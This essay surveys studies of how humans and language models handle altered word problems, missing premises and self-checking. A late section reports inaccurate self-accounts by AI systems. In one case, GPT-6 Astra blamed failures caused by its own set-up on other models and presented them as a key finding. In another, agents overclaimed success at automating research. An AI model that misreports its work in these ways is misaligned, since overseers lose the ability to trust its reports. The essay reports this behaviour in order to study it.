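Adding an irrelevant fact to a problem tests whether a solver can tell which information matters. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues ran the best-known machine version of this test in their 2024 study, GSM-Symbolic. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five. Irrelevant facts like this one lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

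Subtracting them is a mistake, but a solver might do it because textbook authors seldom mention a number that has no use. A reader who knows this convention may look for something to do with the five. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) argues generally for treating mathematics as something people write to communicate. Extra facts also trouble some children. In 1999, Pasolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto linked poor problem solving to irrelevant information intruding on working memory.

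A longer problem with an extra clause could be harder for several reasons. To separate them, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares three kinds of addition:

- Clauses that sound relevant, like the one about small kiwis, lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points.
- Plain filler that contained a number lowered it by 5 to 7 points.
- Plain filler without a number made no detectable difference.

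Length therefore did not cause the errors. When the models reasoned step by step, an extra number alone hurt performance about half as much as a misleading clause. A person using direct translation would show the same pattern, since a solver who collects numbers will also collect the useless ones. A tester who adds only misleading clauses can't tell whether a model misunderstood the clause or used every number in the problem.

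### Missing facts

In 1980, researchers at a French institute for mathematics teaching asked young children how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Strohmaier and colleagues report that 78% of the first- and second-graders gave an age, for example by adding 26 and 10. Accounts of the study usually give the figure as 76 of 97 children.

These children may have known that livestock doesn't determine a captain's age and still given a number, because they expected every question in a mathematics lesson to have a numerical answer. Schoenfeld called this behaviour "suspension of sense-making".

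Older pupils also ignore facts that a problem leaves them to supply. In 1994, Lieven Verschaffel, Erik De Corte and Sabien Lasure gave 75 ten- and eleven-year-olds ten problems in which the obvious calculation leads to an unrealistic answer. In one, Steve buys four 2.5-metre planks and wants to cut them into 1-metre planks. The total length is 10 metres, which suggests 10 planks, but he can cut only two from each, so he gets 8. Only 17% of the pupils' responses took reality into account.

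Against this background, it is surprising that *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) says humans are often immune to questions with missing premises. The paper gives no human results. One of its test questions is to calculate ln(a + b) without the values of a and b, and adults would surely notice that this is impossible. It is less certain that they would notice a missing number in a longer story.

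Fan and colleagues call a premise missing if the complete question has exactly one logically valid answer and removing the premise leaves it with none or several. They removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, had people discard any that were still solvable, and counted how often a model identified the gap and then either declined to answer or asked for more information.

| Model | Abstained when a fact was missing | Tokens, fact missing | Tokens, complete problem |
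|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The first two models in the table are not reasoning models. Apart from o1, the reasoning models abstained less often, even though they wrote far more when a fact was missing. When R1 was asked for the value of a and given no other information, it produced thousands of tokens and answered 2. The reasoning models often noticed early that something was missing, then went back over the question and tried to guess what the user meant.

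That makes it harder to call the low scores a failure of comprehension. The scoring is also strict. A model that points out the gap, states a sensible assumption and answers on that basis does not count as abstaining, although many teachers would be pleased with such an answer.

Strohmaier and colleagues used finer categories, recording whether a model calculated without comment, noticed something odd but carried on, dealt with the difficulty, or declined to answer. On problems like the one about planks, the share of answers that dealt with the difficulty rose from 47% for GPT-3.5 to 85% for o3. The problems weren't identical to those given to the 75 pupils, but o3 clearly didn't behave like most of those pupils.

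Nonsensical problems were harder. The models declined to answer about a third of them, mostly those like the captain's age problem, where the numbers have nothing to do with the question. But o3 calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical problems without comment. On one problem, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, and its response described this as unusual but continued.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told each model "You're solving a mathematical word problem", which implies that there is a solution. Ordinary benchmarks give the same impression. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 random problems from SVAMP, a popular set of elementary questions. They expected all of them to be standard, but nine were nonsensical. A model that declined to answer those nine would normally lose marks.

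They conclude that language models have perfected the art of solving word problems without making sense of them. They argue in part that a model asked for three plus two doesn't calculate, but has only learned which word usually comes next. The work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 contradicts this, since the model combined an estimate of the sum's size with a separate result for the last digit. It is also hard to see how o3 could handle 85% of the realistic problems without using any knowledge of planks or other everyday things. The results do support the narrower conclusion that models often fail to question a problem that looks normal.

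This weakness persisted in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and compared them with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, although the instruction-tuned models' advantage came from four of the six pairs. Here too, the reasoning models tended to identify the missing information early.

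If models can detect that a problem is missing information, a little training should be enough to change how they respond. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that after training on just one problem with a missing sentence, a model abstained much more often on other unanswerable questions. The improvement vanished when the researchers put the sentence back and trained on the complete problem instead. Even a prompt that asked for an answer to "a general question" without supplying the question worked well, with a score of 83.2%.

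One example can't have taught the model much about mathematics. It more likely changed which responses the model treats as acceptable, much as a teacher might for a class by saying that some of today's questions are impossible. This change need not make a model overly cautious on answerable problems. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), training on questions with missing premises did not reduce performance on 450 answerable Omni-MATH problems, and it reduced unproductive hesitation.

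### New numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a solver knows the method or has only memorized the answer. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, however, so a failure doesn't always mean that the solver memorized the answer. Children find 22 − 3 harder than 25 − 3, for example, because they have to borrow from the tens. The models that Opedal and colleagues tested showed almost no such effect, with only one significant result in 23 tests. Two problems that are equally hard for children may therefore not be equally hard for a machine.

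The main part of GSM-Symbolic does not involve irrelevant facts. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and they took this as a sign that language models do not reason logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. Their analysis takes into account that some templates are harder than others, and that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. It works roughly like this:

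1. Each template gets its own baseline difficulty, and the analysis estimates how much being a new version lowers the odds of a correct answer.
2. A computer draws 100 templates at random from the original 100, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and makes the estimate again. It does this 2,000 times.
3. If nearly all the estimates point the same way, the drop is unlikely to depend on a few unusual questions.

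Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not thought important. Długosz and colleagues measured how large the numbers were by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 10 and 100 scores 1 + 2 = 3, and one containing 100 and 1,000 scores 5. After they controlled for this score, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

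The remaining failures had various causes. One small model, phi-2, stopped losing accuracy when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it probably had trouble with calculation. Another, gemma-2b, recovered when the worked examples in its instructions listed the given quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. Learned patterns seemed the best explanation for only two models.

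A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original questions, one lucky answer raises the baseline by a percentage point, so the test could easily miss a drop of two or three points. But a drop that hard to detect is weak evidence for a sweeping claim about whether machines reason.

Newer models lose very little accuracy when school problems are changed. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and in 1.8% of cases it solved the original problem but not the new version. If both figures refer to all 1,000 problems, it must also have failed about five originals but solved their new versions. Some of the failures on new versions are therefore probably ordinary inconsistency.

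Results on harder problems are similar, with exceptions. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. One version changes details but keeps the method, and the other makes a small change that stops the original method from working. Both versions have a new answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each set for some of the 18 models tested.

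| Model | Original | Same method | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath evidently learned many of the answers in its training data without learning how to get them. Some of the 279 problems come from the part of MATH that developers use for training, and the rest come from the part they are supposed to keep for testing. When the details of the problems changed, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. On the training problems, o1-mini scored 93.9% before the changes and 93.3% after, so its scores show no sign of memorization.

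For the best reasoning models, then, changing a problem's numbers is at most a small obstacle. It still has some effect on competition problems, where o4-mini-high lost about six points on average in the test by Yao and colleagues.

### The same structure in a new story

A solver who understands why a method works should recognise another problem that calls for it, even when the story is different. Teachers hope for this, but psychologists have had great difficulty producing it.

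In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in the early 1980s, students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads to it would explode under a whole army, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. The students then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, so the answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Roughly 10% of students thought of this without the story, about 30% after reading it, and about 75% when the experimenters also hinted that the story might help. Many of the students who failed without the hint therefore had the idea they needed but didn't see that it applied.

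Herbert Simon and John Hayes disguised the Tower of Hanoi as stories about monsters who pass globes to one another or change the globes' sizes. Each story matches the puzzle move for move, but people seldom translated it back into the puzzle. With Kenneth Kotovsky, they later found that the hardest version could take 16 times as long to solve as the easiest. *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* describes work by Bassok, Wu and Olseth showing that a change of roles can also cause difficulty. People who had learned to solve a problem about assigning objects to people found it harder to use the solution when the new problem assigned people to objects.

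Models do far better than this might suggest. Strohmaier and colleagues took 20 word problems from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and gave each one a new story with the same mathematics, in case the models had seen the originals. o3 solved every problem in both versions. The 15-year-olds who took PISA solved 41% of the originals on average.

Changing a problem's story can still matter when it changes the kind of relationship the solver has to picture. Opedal and colleagues paired problems in which someone gives apples away with problems that compare two people's apples, keeping the arithmetic the same. Young children find the comparisons harder. GPT-4 Turbo solved 99.2% of the giving problems and 91.4% of the comparisons. Public collections of word problems contained about 14 times as many giving problems as comparisons, so the model's difficulty may have a different cause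 from the children's.

These results don't show that machines are better than students at applying a method to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak's students met the idea once, in a story, a few minutes before they needed it. A model has been trained on a great many problems of most kinds and may already be able to solve both versions. Using the tumour problem wouldn't remove this difficulty, since the problem and its solution appear in many psychology textbooks. A fairer test would teach the model an invented method in one story, present a second story without mentioning the connection, and compare the result with that of a model that wasn't given the first story.

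### A change that breaks the old method

People who have practised a method can be bad at recognising when it doesn't apply. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out quantities of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, they got jars of 28, 76 and 3 and had to measure 25. The practised method gives 42, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 gives 25. Many of them failed, while people who hadn't practised usually found it easy.

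Huang, Guo and colleagues apply this kind of test to machines. In one of their original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The solver has to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the changed problem, the three present in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the neighbours in either order, so 20 choices work and the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

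Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. It sometimes failed by treating the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answering 1/12, much as Luchins's participants kept using a familiar method on new water-jar problems.

All the models in the table did much worse when the old method no longer worked, but this doesn't by itself show that they were applying it blindly. The PhD students also made these versions harder, so even a careful reader would do worse on them. The kind of mistake is more informative. The researchers checked a sample of 20 errors by hand and blamed memorized methods or assumptions for 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's. If the figure for o1-mini held for all its failures, such mistakes would lower its score by eight or nine points out of 100. Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate, but these mistakes probably did lower scores, by less than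 the drop in the table.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect with puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, the number of people with a virus doubles every day and the whole city is infected after 6 days. Half the city was infected after 5 days, one doubling earlier. The researchers then changed the puzzle so that the number of new cases was the same each day. If nobody was infected at the start, half the city is infected after 3 days. On puzzles changed in this way, the models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5%. On another set, it fell from 99.1% to 1.5%.

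The o1 model did well when the original puzzles had new numbers, but averaged only 10% when the principle changed. In 82.5% of its wrong answers, it treated the changed problem as the original and repeated the original answer. These errors are much better evidence that the model was reusing a method than a low score alone would be. They also show that success with new numbers is little guarantee of understanding, because a solver can apply a method flawlessly to any numbers without checking whether it fits the problem.

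The human comparison is weak. Ma and colleagues split the problems evenly among five researchers from their own laboratory, so only one person attempted each problem. The researchers' accuracy fell by 14% on one set and rose on the other two, where the changes had made the puzzles easier, for example by replacing doubling with a constant increase. A larger group from outside the laboratory might have made more of the mistakes that Luchins saw.

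All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 still do this. The improvement with new numbers doesn't prove that they have stopped, because o1 had already made that improvement and still did it.

### Finding out why a solver failed

A wrong answer to a variant of a problem can come from poor understanding, a memorized answer, an ambiguous question or a sensible guess about what the asker meant. These causes often lead to different replies, so a tester should look at what the solver wrote before counting the answer as a failure.

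Take a problem adapted from Fan and colleagues. James trains three times a week and runs 3 sprints of 60 metres each time, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. The tester deletes the number of training sessions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to such questions into five kinds, which for James would look like this:

| Kind of reply | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
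| Silent invention | "540 metres." | The solver remembered the answer or filled the gap without saying so |
| Stated assumption | "If he trains three times a week, 540 metres." | The solver saw the gap and made a guess |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information." | The solver saw that something was missing |
| Conditional answer | "180 metres times the number of sessions." | The solver saw the gap and did all the work the question allows |
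| Request | "How many times a week does he train?" | The solver knows which fact is missing |

Under CogMath's rule, the response that states its assumption fails because it contains the original answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* ranks a conditional answer or a request for clarification above a bare refusal, and penalizes a definite answer without support. This scoring is closer than CogMath's to what most people would want from a colleague.

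The tester can check whether a bare "540" comes from memory by changing one of the remaining numbers. If each sprint becomes 70 metres and the solver still answers 540, she is repeating the old answer. If she answers 630, she has assumed three sessions and calculated 3 × 3 × 70. Comparing a model's results on problems that were public before its training with its results on similar problems written afterwards also helps, as comparing the two halves of MATH did with MetaMath.

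An answer of 180 may mean that the solver forgot about the week, or read the question as describing everything James does in a week, which is reasonable if the text never mentions separate sessions. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) similarly treats many failures to abstain as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. The tester can ask the solver to restate the question before answering, as the researchers did when they had children recall problems. If the restatement is a fair reading and the answer fits it, the item needs rewriting. Better still, the tester can give the item to several people first and drop it if they disagree about what it means.

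A solver's guess about what the asker intends depends on the situation, so the tester can change the situation while keeping the problem the same. The tester gives one group the items without comment and tells another group that some of them have no answer. Both sets of items should include complete problems, as the test by Zhou and colleagues did. If the warning alone removes most of the failures, the solvers could detect the gaps and had assumed they were supposed to fill them. The people who provide the human baseline should get the same warning, because comparing warned models with unwarned children would only show that the warning works.

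A model can also seem fragile by chance, especially when a tester tries many changes and reports the worst result. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and applies seven families of changes, including rephrasing, typing errors, distracting facts and an added contradiction. A success counts as "robust" if accuracy falls by at most 10 points in every family, and as "spurious" if it falls by 25 points or more in at least one.

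Suppose a solver answers 95% of variants correctly, whatever the change, and gets ten variants from each family. She counts as robust only if she makes at most one mistake in each family. The chance of that is 91% for one family but only 53% for all seven. There is also about an 8% chance that she makes three or more mistakes in some family and her success is labelled spurious, even though none of the changes affects her. Testing that family again with fresh variants would usually correct the label.

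## Testing review and self-checking

Once a solver has an answer, "reviewing" it can mean several things. Marzano Research's *Assist students in monitoring and reflecting on the problem-solving process*, a summary of official American advice to teachers, includes a conversation with a student called Jennie, who is looking for five different numbers with an average of 15. She has tried 6, 12, 16, 20 and 25, and thinks their average is about 17.8. She could do any of these things next:

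- Check the result. Her numbers add up to 79, and 79 ÷ 5 is 15.8, so the average is neither 15 nor 17.8.
- Look for the error. An average of 17.8 would need a total of 89, exactly ten more than the real one, so she probably carried a ten too many.
- Reason backwards from the answer she wants. Five numbers with an average of 15 must add up to 75. Hers come to 4 too many, so changing the 6 to a 2 solves the problem.
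- Draw a lesson for later problems. Two of her numbers are below 15, by 9 and 3, and three are above it, by 1, 5 and 10. The two sides have to balance, and this is true of any average.

Jennie's teacher doesn't notice that 17.8 is wrong but gets her to see that some of the numbers must be above 15 and some below, so Jennie learns something useful from a calculation that nobody has checked.

Pólya's "looking back" includes checking a solution and drawing a lesson from it for use on other problems, but only drawing the lesson is summarization. CogMath counts its backward questions as summarization, although working out a garden's width from the cost of its fence is another problem to solve.

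### How people review their work

Pólya complained that even fairly good students shut their books as soon as they had written out a solution. The German geometry students rarely spent long on checking, while the mathematicians who thought aloud checked their ideas throughout. Researchers have mostly counted checks, so less is known about how often people draw lessons from their work without being asked.

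Some checks catch many more errors than others. Goos and Galbraith, in *Do It This Way! Metacognitive Strategies in Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving* (1996), followed two 16-year-olds working together on problems like this one. A batsman hits a ball towards a fieldsman 65 m away. The ball has a horizontal speed of 28 m/s and reaches a maximum height of 4.9 m. How fast must the fieldsman run to catch it 1.3 m above the ground?

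The ball is 1.3 m high twice, at 1/7 of a second on the way up and at 13/7 seconds on the way down. A student who picks the first time finds that the fieldsman must cover 61 m in that time, or 427 m/s, and should realise that something is wrong. With the second time, the fieldsman has to cover 13 m, which gives the correct answer of 7 m/s. But a student who forgets the 1.3 m and uses the time when the ball reaches the ground gets 4.5 m/s, which is a reasonable speed for a fieldsman, so asking whether the answer makes sense won't reveal the mistake.

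Reasoning backwards has a similar limit. Suppose someone fencing the 6 m by 4 m garden at €5 per metre thinks the perimeter is 6 + 4 = 10 m and gets a cost of €50. To check, she divides €50 by €5 to get 10 m, subtracts 6 m, and recovers the width of 4 m. This check catches arithmetic slips, but she has repeated her misunderstanding of perimeter, so it confirms the wrong answer.

A second person may not share the first person's misunderstanding. Goos and Galbraith found that their two students generally benefited from taking complementary roles in monitoring their work, though unhelpful interactions sometimes held them back. The study followed only this pair, for ten weeks, so it shows that this can happen but can't establish how often it does.

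### What prompting does

Marzano Research summarizes advice from the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education. The Clearinghouse recommends giving students in grades 4 to 8 prompts to monitor and reflect on their work, and rates the evidence for this as strong.

That rating covers far more than review. Of the five sample questions for students, only the last, on why an approach did or didn't work, is about reviewing a solution. Only the last of the six steps in the sample task list is to check the solution. The rest are about understanding the problem, choosing an approach and carrying it out.

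Experiments on such prompts also tend to combine reviewing with other steps. In 2003, Bracha Kramarski and Zemira Mevarech compared four ways of teaching 384 eighth-graders. Students who learned to question themselves about their work did better than those who didn't, and did best when they also worked in groups. This is good evidence for the training as a whole, but the students also asked themselves what the problem was about and which strategy suited it, so the results don't show how much they gained from reviewing their answers.

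Goos and Galbraith contrast Schoenfeld's success in training college students with Frank Lester's less positive results in seventh grade, which is within the range the advice covers. Lester's difficulties were attributed to the younger students' limited knowledge and to problems running unfamiliar kinds of lessons.

Even a teacher's demonstration of how to review an answer can miss an assumption. In another example from Marzano Research, Denver usually gets 60 inches of snow a year and Vail 350, and last year both had 10 inches less than the year before. The teacher calculates declines of 17% and 3%, rereads the problem, and decides the answer makes sense. But the percentages depend on how much snow fell the year before, and the problem gives only the usual amounts. The teacher assumes these amounts are the same, both when solving the problem and when checking the answer.

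### When checking raises the score

Suppose a solver gets 80% of problems right, and a checker catches 60% of the wrong answers but rejects 5% of the right ones. The checker could be another person, a program or the solver herself.

Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The checker rejects 120 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones, and accepts the other 840. Of those, 760 are right, so about 90% of accepted answers are right. The checker hasn't corrected any answers yet, so the final number of right answers depends on what happens to the 160 it rejected.

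The table shows the possibilities, with a stronger solver for comparison.

| What happens after a rejection | Right answers, solver at 80% | Right answers, solver at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| The solver keeps the answer anyway | 800 | 980 |
| The solver leaves the question blank | 760 | 931 |
| A new attempt is right 20% of the time | 792 | 943 |
| A new attempt is right 50% of the time | 840 | 962 |
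| A new attempt is right 80% of the time | 888 | 980 |
| Someone else corrects every rejected answer | 920 | 992 |

Trying again helps only if the new attempts are right more often than the rejected answers were. For the weaker solver, 40 of the 160 rejected answers were right, so new attempts have to succeed more than 25% of the time. The stronger solver makes only 20 mistakes. The checker catches 12 of them but also rejects 49 right answers, so new attempts have to succeed more than 80% of the time (49 out of 61) to avoid lowering the score. That may be hard, because the rejected answers include those to most of the problems the solver found difficult.

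The same checker can therefore help a weak solver and harm a strong one. Leaving questions blank gives both solvers fewer right answers, but it also cuts wrong answers from 200 to 80 for the weaker solver and from 20 to 8 for the stronger one. Giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones would be worthwhile for an engineer sizing a bridge, but not for a student taking an exam with no penalty for guessing.

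Extra work can also raise the score without any checking. If the weaker solver made three independent attempts at every problem and took the majority answer, she would get at least 896 right. A tester who wants to attribute a higher score to review should therefore compare review with the same amount of work on fresh attempts.

### Whether mastery requires review

An adult who works out that the fence costs €100 and moves on hasn't shown a lack of mastery. She may know from experience that she rarely gets such sums wrong, and the stronger solver in the table would often do worse by second-guessing herself. The adult also doesn't need to draw a lesson from the problem if she already knew how to solve all problems of that kind.

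Requiring that she be able to check the answer if asked is easier to justify. If she can't say why €50 would be wrong, she may have followed a procedure without understanding it. But counting checks in a recording or a reasoning trace measures what she does unprompted, not what she is able to do. A tester should report the two separately, and the solver shouldn't lose credit for mastering the problem because she didn't check a correct answer.

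### Models checking their own answers

Early language models were poor at correcting themselves. In a 2024 study, Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and then revise it. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly from 75.9%, but rose to 84.3% when the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising correct answers.

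The table suggests this happened because GPT-4 began with so few errors that even a small tendency to abandon right answers could outweigh its corrections. With the answer key, no right answers were rejected, so revision could only help. Those models are old, and nobody had trained them to reason at length.

Reasoning models constantly review their answers but usually don't change them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight of these models on five sets of mathematics problems, using 3,427 traces from each model. They used another language model to mark every line that gave a candidate answer, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. People checked 426 of the marks and accepted 94%.

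More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. If a model's first answer is right and the model then confirms it five times, all five reflections count as confirmatory, even though there was nothing to correct. The share of wrong first answers that a model fixes is a more informative measure.

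An experiment by Kang and colleagues with the model Qwen3-8B gives a rough estimate of how many errors a model removes by working past its first answer. When a small program stopped the model at its first candidate answer, the model got 80.9% of the problems right on average, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing therefore removed about four of the roughly 19 errors per 100 problems, or a fifth. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.4%, removing more than half of the errors. Both shares may be a little too high, because the program will sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer.

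The study also leaves out checks that a model makes before its first candidate answer, though the mathematicians did much of their checking at that stage. A model that tests each line as it goes could have very accurate first answers and little to correct afterwards.

The models seemed to put their effort in the wrong places. They reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although their first answers to easy problems were more likely to be right.

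### Training a model to check

Kang and colleagues tested whether training a model on text full of reflection makes it better at correcting itself. They cut reasoning traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models on each version, with the same total amount of text.

Models trained on the longest version scored about four percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of that gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. A higher score after such training is therefore not evidence of better self-checking. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from seeing several ways to approach each problem.

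Training on examples of successful correction didn't help either. In another experiment, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from traces that all included a wrong answer followed by a right one. When it later produced a wrong candidate answer, its next one was right 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% when the training traces contained no such corrections.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had more success in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing proofs. Instead of hoping that checking would emerge from imitation, its developers trained it directly:

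1. A verifier learned to grade proofs as human experts had graded them, and to describe the faults it found.
2. A second check tested whether those faults were real, so that the verifier couldn't earn credit by inventing them.
3. The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them, and earned a reward for an accurate assessment. It therefore did better by admitting a flaw than by claiming that a bad proof was complete.

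The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for North American undergraduates. It reached its highest scores by writing and checking many proofs for each problem, so those scores don't measure how well it would review a single attempt. But they are strong evidence that language models can usefully check mathematics. The second step also deals with the weakness in the earlier calculation, which was that the checker rejected good work.

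Lean can give a model outside feedback on formal proofs, much as the answer key did for GPT-3.5, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own judgement.

### Review in research work

Most work can't be checked against an answer key or with a proof checker such as Lean. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and analysing data, and has people grade the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

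A model that overrates its own work in this way will accept more of its own mistakes than other people's, so testing it only on other people's solutions may overstate how well it checks its own. Relying on a first attempt is less clearly a fault. A strong model's first answer to a school problem is nearly always right, but a first draft of a research plan can usually be improved, and the model has no quick way to find out how.

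*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on earlier versions of the models, describes a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It noticed the missing answers, as a checker should, but attributed them to the other models' abilities instead of its own set-up and presented them as a key finding.

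*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", also reports overclaiming. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain.

These tasks come from one organisation and are very different from school mathematics, so the results are little evidence of whether the same models can check a sum. But they suggest that skill at checking problems with definite answers may not carry over to work where someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

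There is less evidence about whether models draw lessons from their work. Epoch AI has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they improve. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence so far that the models learn from experience. Newer models may do better, and the lessons that help in a board game may differfrom those that help in mathematics.

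### What to score and how

Checking deserves its own score. The tester gives the solver a mixture of right and wrong solutions, asks which are right, and reports both the share of errors caught and the share of right solutions rejected. Both numbers are needed because a solver could catch every error by rejecting everything. The mixture should include the solver's own earlier solutions and equally good ones by others, without saying whose they are. If the solver accepts more of its own wrong solutions than of the others', it shows the bias that Epoch AI observed.

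False rejections are rare, so measuring their rate takes many correct solutions. If a test has only 40, a solver who rejects 5% of correct solutions will reject about two. But a solver who rejects 10% has more than a one-in-five chance of rejecting two or fewer, so the test could easily fail to distinguish the two solvers.

Finding errors is worth scoring separately if solvers will have to correct their own work. In ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2024, the solver must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, and some solutions have no errors. Unlike in SMART's review task, the score doesn't depend on how the solver classifies the error.

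To test repair, the tester lets the solver revise her answers and counts how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The type of mistake also matters. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) compared the category of failure before and after models reflected, to see whether they repeated the same kind of mistake. A student who corrects her arithmetic but still thinks a rectangle's perimeter is length plus width hasn't fixed her more important mistake.

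Reasoning backwards should count towards solving. A correct answer to a backward question shows that the solver can handle the same relationship with a different unknown, but not that she would use backward reasoning to check her work.

Drawing a lesson is the hardest to test, because a well-written summary may have no effect on what the solver does next. The tester needs a later problem to see whether it does. After Jennie's problem, for example, the tester could ask what a student with an average of 70 on four tests must score on the fifth to raise her average to 72. Her four scores total 8 points less than they would at an average of 72, so she needs 72 + 8 = 80. If people who worked on Jennie's problem first find this easier than people who first worked on an unrelated one, they probably learned something from Jennie's problem.

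The later problems should include some where the lesson fails. Marzano Research warns that students who reflect on an earlier problem may simply reuse its method, and advises asking them why it might not work this time. For example, suppose a driver covers 120 km at 40 km/h and another 120 km at 60 km/h. The two halves take three hours and two hours, so the average speed is 48 km/h. Someone who has learned only that averages balance may well answer 50, forgetting that the driver spends longer at the lower speed.

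A language model doesn't normally change between conversations, so the tester has to include the earlier problem and the model's work on it when asking the later question. A test that asks each question separately, as CogMath does, can't detect whether the model learned from an earlier problem. The method should also be new to the model, perhaps an invented operation like the one in the pyramid problems, because a model that already understands averages can't learn about them from the Jennie example.

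## Whether a human criterion means the same for a machine

When a student solves a problem, can solve it again with new numbers and can explain each step, her teacher can be fairly confident about how she will do on the next one. That confidence comes from experience with other students. A tester who applies the same criterion to a language model needs separate evidence that it works for models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare testing a model without such evidence to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

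### Equal ability, equal chances

Testers call the property they need measurement invariance. A question has it if solvers of equal ability have equal chances of passing, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use a 1993 definition by William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the result, ξ is the solver's ability, y is a particular level of ability, and g is the group, such as people or machines. F is the distribution of possible results. If we know a solver's ability, learning that it is a machine should not change our forecast of its result.

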